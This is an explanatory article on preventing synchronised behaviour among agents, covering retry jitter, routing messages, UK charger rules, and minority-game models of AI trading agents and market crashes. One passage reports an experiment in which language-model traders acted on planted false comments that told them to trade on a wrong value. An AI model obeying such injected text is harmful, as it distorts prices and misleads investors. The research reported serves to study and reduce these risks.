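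The delay is private, because each computer draws its own number. If two computers are competing, their chance of colliding again is 1/2 after the first collision, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third. Because the range doubles after each collision, the computers don't need to know how many others are waiting. Computers in a larger group collide more often, so they soon spread out further. The fixed switching probability of Reents and colleagues, by contrast, has to suit the size of the group.

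Programs that call an online service often retry a rejected request within seconds, doubling the wait after each further rejection. Doubling alone doesn't spread out agents that were rejected together. Suppose 1,000 agents contact a server at once, and it accepts up to 100 requests per second and rejects the rest. If the 900 rejected agents all wait exactly 1 second, then 2, then 4 and so on, they keep arriving together. The server accepts 100 each time, and the last agents get through after 511 seconds. If each agent instead retries at a random moment within each of these waits, a rough calculation suggests that all of them get through within about 15 seconds.

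A random number generator outside the language model should set how long an AI agent waits, since copies of a model tend to make the same choice even when they need to differ. Mori and Johnson tried something similar: a program reversed each agent's final decision with 15% probability. They report that this kept decisions more random than setting the model's temperature to 0.7 did, but give no figures.

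However, reversing decisions at random doesn't solve the problem of excessive demand. If four agents want to use a service with a capacity of 2 in every round, the program still lets each of them through 85% of the time, and the system is overloaded in 89% of rounds. If the service can eventually handle every request, random retry delays work better because they spread the requests over a longer period.

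### Network messages that fall into step

Machines can also start acting at the same time without a shared signal. In the early 1990s, many routers sent their neighbours an updated list of routes at fixed intervals, such as every 30 seconds. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) showed how these messages can become synchronised even if the routers start at different times.

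The routers synchronize because each one restarts its timer only after processing the updates that have arrived. If two routers send at nearly the same time, each processes the other's update before restarting its timer. Both timers therefore restart at about the same moment, and the routers send together again 30 seconds later. Other routers can join them in the same way, until almost all of them are sending at once and their processors are overloaded.

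The lecture slides *Advanced Computer Networks* describe the kind of problem that prompted this research. Someone sent 1,000 test messages from Berkeley to MIT, one per second, and some went missing at regular intervals. The suspected cause was synchronised routing updates.

Floyd and Jacobson found that traffic becomes synchronised abruptly, and that adding a single router can generally take it from completely unsynchronised to completely synchronised. A network that works well in a small test may therefore fail suddenly as it grows.

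They also calculated how much randomness prevents this. A simple remedy based on their work is for each router to wait a random time between 15 and 45 seconds before its next routine update, instead of a fixed 30 seconds. Each router draws a new private delay every time. The routers still send every 30 seconds on average, so in this case randomness alone is enough, without slowing them down.

AI agents that check a tool at regular intervals could synchronize in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 agents query a server every ten minutes, at different times, and each restarts its timer when it gets a reply. If the server stalls for ten minutes and then answers them all at once, all the timers restart together. The agents will then keep querying the server at the same moment unless their intervals include some randomness.

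### Car chargers that start at different times

British law requires private randomness in electric car charging. Under the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charge point must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging a car or changes the charging rate. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over a network. According to the UK government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations*, the rules cover charge points sold for private use at homes and workplaces since 30 June 2022.

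In the consultation document *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the government says the delay is meant to prevent sudden jumps in demand when many cars respond to the same signal or incentive, which it calls "herding". The rules themselves could cause some of this herding, because they also require charge points to have default charging hours outside peak times. These hours help move demand away from the peak, but they may also give many cars the same starting time.

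Suppose 100,000 cars are set to start charging at midnight, each drawing 7 kilowatts. Without a delay, demand would jump by 700 megawatts at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it would rise by about 70 megawatts per minute, which gives power stations time to respond.

After ten minutes, however, demand would be the same 700 megawatts. The delay makes the rise gradual but doesn't lower the peak, because cars usually charge for much longer than ten minutes. Lowering the peak requires spreading the starting times over a period longer than the charging time. If each car needs two hours and starts at a random time within a four-hour period, only about half of the cars will be charging at the busiest time.

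The 2021 rules also let the owner cancel the delay. The UK government found that some companies had taken this to mean that users could switch it off permanently. Permanent cancellation would make the delay least reliable among users who always want to start at once. Under the draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, cancelling the delay would affect only one use. The draft keeps the ten-minute default and would extend it to certain heating appliances and home batteries from 31 December 2027.

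Appliances may also act together after a power cut, by all switching back on when the supply returns. The consultation proposes that each appliance restart at a random time, unless a person switches it on by hand. The government plans to recommend this at first and make it compulsory later.

The delay doesn't apply while an outside company is directly controlling an appliance. One command from such a company could make 100,000 chargers respond at once, so the grid depends on the company to stagger its commands. The government plans to address this through these companies' licences. A single AI system that managed many customers' appliances would raise the same problem, and private randomness in each appliance would not help if the system's commands bypassed it.

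### Waiting and then looking again

An agent with switching inertia may decide not to switch at all, but these delays only postpone when a charge point starts. After the delay, it starts regardless of how many others are already charging. If a service has too little capacity for everyone, agents should check it again after waiting.

Suppose the 1,000 agents that saw 100 free places on a server each wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, then check the status again and send a request only if there is still room. About 1.7 agents check each second, so the places fill after about a minute. If the status is always ten seconds out of date, about 17 more agents send requests that fail because the status doesn't yet show that the server is full. Without the wait, 900 requests would have failed.

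If N agents spread their checks over a period W and the status is T out of date, about NT/W requests will fail. Doubling W halves the failures but also doubles the time the server takes to fill. The agents don't have to predict what the others will do, but someone has to choose a W that suits the size of the group.

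## Does the result carry over to AI agents trading in markets?

Switching inertia would probably calm some markets but not others, because a market is only partly a Minority Game. Unlike a driver, who loses time by joining a crowded road, a trader who buys with the crowd makes money if the crowd keeps buying. Traders can therefore have a good reason to herd, and if they are slow to change course, a wrong price may last longer.

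### When it pays to follow the crowd

In the simplest market models, each trader buys or sells one unit per round, and the price rises if there are more buyers than sellers. Let A be the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. Under a minority payoff, each buyer loses A points and each seller gains A points, so traders do best by choosing the side with fewer traders.

In *The $-Game*, Andersen and Sornette object that traders don't make money this way. A buyer's profit depends on how the price moves after the purchase, so in their "dollar game" the payoff for buying is the value of A in the next round. Suppose 60 of 100 traders buy in one round and 70 in the next, so that A is 20 and then 40. A first-round buyer loses 20 points in the Minority Game but gains 40 in the dollar game. If only 30 traders buy in the second round, A is −40 and the buyer loses 40 points in the dollar game.

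The two payoffs can rank traders very differently. In a Minority Game with 501 agents, Andersen and Sornette also tracked how much money each agent would have made. The agent with the best score did consistently badly, while the agent with the worst score did relatively well.

Whether traders face a minority or a majority payoff depends on what they expect the price to do. Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, derives both games from the same market mechanism. A fundamentalist, who thinks the price moves around a fixed value, expects it to fall back after a crowd has pushed it up and would rather have sold, which gives a minority payoff. A trend-follower expects the rise to continue and would rather have bought, which gives a majority payoff.

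*Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* gives the payoffs that traders expect when N of them place orders of equal size:

- **In the majority:** −2ψ|A|/(N + |A|)
- **In the minority:** 2ψ|A|/(N − |A|)

Here ψ is positive for fundamentalists and negative for trend-followers. With 60 buyers and 40 sellers, a fundamentalist expects to lose ψ/3 by buying and gain ψ/2 by selling. A trend-follower expects to gain |ψ|/3 by buying and lose |ψ|/2 by selling.

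Marsili finds that expecting a price rise to reverse and expecting it to continue are both self-fulfilling. If most traders expect a reversal, they sell and the price falls. If most expect the rise to continue, they buy and the price keeps rising. A market can also alternate between the two. *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians* models a market in which following the crowd is profitable while the imbalance between buyers and sellers is small, and opposing it is profitable once the imbalance is large. Small imbalances therefore grow until traders act to reduce them.

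How often traders act also affects whether the result carries over. *Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets* splits a trader's profit into two parts. Opening or closing a position works like a Minority Game, because a trader who buys with the crowd pays a higher price. Holding the position works like a majority game, because the holder gains if others keep buying. Agents with inertia would trade less often and hold for longer, so the majority part would matter more to their profit. Inertia could therefore move a market away from the conditions in which inertia is known to reduce herding.

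### Two ways of staying put

Andersen and Sornette simulated the dollar game with a market maker, a dealer who buys whatever the agents want to sell and sells whatever they want to buy. When agents could buy or sell without limit, the price always went to zero or grew without bound within a few tens or hundreds of rounds. A "stubborn majority" kept placing the same order. When the majority was buying, each round of purchases raised the price, so the buyers profited from continuing, at the market maker's expense.

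The price behaved much more like a real market price when each agent could hold only one position at a time, either owning a unit or betting on a fall. An agent holding a position places no more orders, so it adds to demand only when it switches position. Stubbornness then no longer drives the price directly, but it can still be profitable because the market maker adjusts the price according to its own holdings. Agents always beat the market maker when they had a memory of one round and always lost to it when they had a memory of eleven.

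Inertia can therefore mean two things in a market. An agent may keep placing the same order, which pushes the price further each round, or keep holding the same position, which doesn't move the price. The standard Minority Game has only the first kind because every agent must pick a side each round, although Yeung and Zhang describe variants in which agents can stay out.

A simple calculation, not from these papers, shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 agents buy an overpriced share every round, and the price rises by 1% per round when all of them buy. News then gives them all a reason to sell, but each agent has only a 10% chance of reconsidering in each round. Buyers outnumber sellers for another six rounds, and the price rises by a further 2.4%. If all the agents had reconsidered at once, the price would have started to fall immediately.

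Now suppose that each agent already owns one share and cannot buy more. After the news, about 100 agents sell in the first round and 90 in the second, instead of all 1,000 at once. The price doesn't rise any further, and it falls more gradually. It still takes longer to reach the right level, but a sudden crash is less likely.

### AI traders that react alike

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI trader's order into two parts. The first is proportional to the gap between a share's true value and its price, and moves the price towards that value. The second, the residual, includes reactions to recent price trends or to the way a news story is written. In a large population of traders, the residuals largely cancel out if they are independent, but not if they are correlated.

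Suppose there are N traders, the residual of each has variance s², and the average correlation between two traders' residuals is r. The variance of the average residual is

(1 − r)s²/N + r s²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so r s² is a floor. The formula is equivalent to Mori and Johnson's for the total demand on a service.

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven language models 64 market scenarios that differed in mispricing, recent trend, price swings and analysts' opinions. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, so r is about 0.48. The formula gives a variance of about 0.012 for the average of seven such models and 0.010 for the average of a million. The residuals of any number of these models therefore cancel out no better than those of about two independent traders.

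More capable models were more alike. A pair's average score on general ability tests strongly predicted how closely its residuals matched. Models from the same company were not significantly more or less alike than models from different companies, so buying models from several companies may not make traders much more independent.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations, and the link with capability is probably less certain than the statistics suggest. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of each model's own randomness, so individual trades would be less correlated than 0.48. Not every residual is a mistake, because reacting to a price trend can be sensible.

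In a second experiment, the higher the proportion of AI traders, the closer a stock's price stayed to its true value. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one stock, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They mixed AI traders with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The table shows the results when all traders used the same model and there were no noise traders.

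| Model | Increase in order size per dollar of mispricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The models that responded more strongly to mispricing left less of it, although three models are too few to establish a rule. A strong response to a shared signal causes the overshoot in the Minority Game, but it helped here because the signal gave the traders a good estimate of the right price.

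The benefit disappeared when the shared information was false. In each round of another version, all the AI traders read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. The pricing error then grew with the share of AI traders, and with no noise traders it was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions.

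### What inertia would do to these prices

Ross and colleagues did not vary inertia, so the following is an inference from their pricing rule. In their market, the price moves in proportion to the average order. If all traders respond equally to mispricing, they remove a fixed fraction k of it each round. If each trader instead acts with probability q per round and otherwise places no order, the fraction removed falls to qk.

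When the information is accurate, inertia slows a useful correction. If k is 0.5 and the true value jumps by $20, the average error over the next 33 rounds is about $1.20 at q = 1 and $5.90 at q = 0.2. Inertia can help in a thin market, where a small order moves the price a lot and k may be above 2. Without inertia, the traders then overshoot by more than the original gap, as they do above the critical learning rate in the Minority Game. At k = 2.5, setting q to 0.2 would turn growing swings into a steady approach to the right price.

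When traders share false information, inertia delays the resulting price error but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a share is worth $100 and every trader believes it is worth $75. At k = 0.5, the price falls below $80 after three rounds if q is 1, and after 16 rounds if q is 0.2. In both cases it ends up at $75. This is like concentration on the roads, where slower switching didn't change which road the warned agents preferred.

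The delay is useful if somebody corrects the mistake in time. If the traders learn the truth after five rounds, the lowest price is about $76 without inertia and $90 with it. But the price also recovers more slowly with inertia, so the errors over all the rounds add up to $125 either way. A smaller fall may still do less harm, for example if a large one would force traders with borrowed money to sell.

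Inertia helps more when the traders' shared mistakes change from round to round. They might overvalue the share in one round and undervalue it in the next, and slow trading averages these errors over time. If the mistakes in different rounds are independent and k is 0.5, setting q to 0.2 lowers the variance of the pricing error to about a sixth of what it would be without inertia. Adding more traders can't reduce this error, because the mistakes are shared.

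### How many similar agents does a crash take?

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models trade and then simulated a market of agents that behave the same way. They showed each model a series of market situations in which it owned 300 shares. Without news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash often sold after a large fall if its shares had already lost money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes did the same, but also bought after falls if it had just acquired its shares.

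The simulated market runs for an hour and trades one stock, worth $100 a share. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each AI agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, though not all agents decide at the same time. When an agent sells, it sells all its shares in one order.

An outside seller then sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered the price by 2.6% when there were no AI agents. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in 94%. It took more Gemini agents to reach similar rates, with 58% at 600 agents and 92% at 800. Luna agents made no difference.

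The crash therefore became likely over a narrow range of group sizes, but the numbers apply only to this market. When the value traders bought and sold twice as much, the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was only 2.2%. The agents' behaviour is also uncertain because Wang and Saxena based it on nine answers per situation. When they resampled these answers, the crash rate with 300 DeepSeek agents ranged from 40% to 100%.

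They also simulated a larger sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowers the price about as much as the 2010 "Flash Crash", when US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. The table shows the average deepest fall for 400 DeepSeek agents that decide at different speeds.

| Time between an agent's decisions | Fall after the smaller sale | Fall after the larger sale |
|---|---|---|
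| 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |
| 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 60 to 600 seconds, different for each agent | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| No AI agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |

This comes close to a test of inertia in trading agents, and the slower agents did much less damage. They gave the value traders more time to buy between one group's sales and the next group's. But the share's true value never changed in these runs, so every sale below $100 was a mistake. If the value had fallen, slower agents would have taken longer to bring the price down to it.

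But agents can also overreact to true news. When Wang and Saxena lowered the true value by 8%, their 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Agents that slowed down might have avoided part of this overshoot.

Selling in smaller steps also helped. When each of the 400 DeepSeek agents split its sale into four orders, the larger sale lowered the price by 11.2% instead of 17.3%. Sun and Li's small steps towards a better route work similarly.

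Variety among the agents had mixed effects. An equal mix of the three models limited the fall to 12.8%, because the third of the agents that used Luna did not sell. Giving DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities reduced the fall to 14.1%. But the same personalities made the market less stable with Luna agents, because those told to be momentum traders sold when the price fell. With 400 Luna agents, the fall after the larger sale grew from 9.2% to 12.7%, and the smaller sale now caused a crash in every run.

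### Stopping everyone or slowing each agent

A trading halt stops every trader at once, including those who would have bought at the lower price. When it ends, they can all start again at the same time. Inertia instead makes each agent less likely to trade, whatever the others do.

US exchanges use a trading halt called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the rule reduced the price drop after the larger sale from 17.3% to 12.9%. It made no difference after the smaller sale, probably because the price fell slowly enough for the five-minute average to fall with it.

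A freeze that applied only to the AI agents worked better. A program outside the language model blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, while the value traders kept buying. Prices then fell no further than they would have without any AI agents. But the freeze also interrupted normal trading, stopping 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times in an hour without a shock.

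Wang and Saxena also tried barring each agent from trading once it had lost 3% and capping its holding at 300 shares. Together, these limits prevented the agents from deepening the fall after the larger sale and kept the fall to 3.3% after the smaller one. Like inertia, the trading ban makes agents hold their positions, but only after a loss.

A common alternative is a stop-loss order, which sells a trader's shares when the price falls to a set level. With stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger others, which triggered still more.

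A stop-loss is a switching threshold. In the Minority Game, agents that leave the crowded side relieve the crowding, which makes the others less likely to follow. But in a falling market, each sale lowers the price and brings the remaining agents closer to their own thresholds. A threshold that delays selling can therefore make the eventual crash worse if many agents share it.

### Can a prompt make AI traders slower to switch?

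*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI traders choose between fundamental trading, which looks at company accounts, and technical trading, which looks at price patterns. For each of four models, 32 agents traded five US shares at actual 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, the agents learned how many agents were using each style and how much the other style had earned, then decided whether to switch.

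A prompt can give AI traders something like inertia. Half the agents had a prompt that described them as loss-averse and likely to postpone big changes after a loss. With all four models, these agents stayed with their style through larger drops in returns than the other agents. When the researchers compared a loss-averse agent with one of the others, the loss-averse agent had the higher score in 76 to 84% of cases, depending on the model.

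Prompting agents to follow the majority had a clear effect only on Qwen agents. Even that result may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues ran 16 such tests and this one narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The experiment's score measures how large a drop in returns the agents stayed through, not how often they switched, so it doesn't show how much inertia the prompt added. The agents' trades also had no effect on prices, which means the experiment can't show whether loss-averse agents would make a market calmer.

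The effect of inertia would probably depend on which trading style the agents kept. Inertia would keep fundamental traders trading against mispricing, but it might also keep technical traders following a trend. At one review in August 2024, 25 of the 32 agents in a simulation were technical traders. More inertia at that point would have kept technical traders in the majority, which might have amplified price movements.

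### What regulators have said

The Bank of England's concern about AI trading has grown quickly. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding as a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was working with other countries to test how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

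In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could "amplify volatility in stress" (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Seers (2026) reports that the Bank was considering safeguards that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

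Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives, according to extracts published by the law firm Burges Salmon. This would resemble switching inertia more than a halt does, because it would change how each agent trades before a crisis begins. It might also help with the problem that a fast agent can profit when all the others are slow.

In November 2026, Hall warned that AI trading agents could amplify price swings, collude, and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown that both individual agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to control. It also said that shared technologies and providers are making financial firms more closely connected.

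There is concern in the US as well as in Britain. Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on a congressional committee sent the US securities regulator 13 questions in June 2026 about correlated decisions and herding by AI trading agents. By September, the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents could trade.

Direct evidence of AI agents herding in real markets is still scarce. The Flash Crash involved automated trading, but it happened long before language models could trade. The Bank's November report describes a more recent case of traders with similar strategies moving together, though it doesn't attribute this to AI. Hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing appear to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, but the effect on other markets was limited.

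Evidence that AI agents make similar judgements is stronger. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market, where people bet on future events, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the variance formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.68, so the forecasters' errors cancelled out only a little. This does not show whether the forecasters would all trade at the same time.
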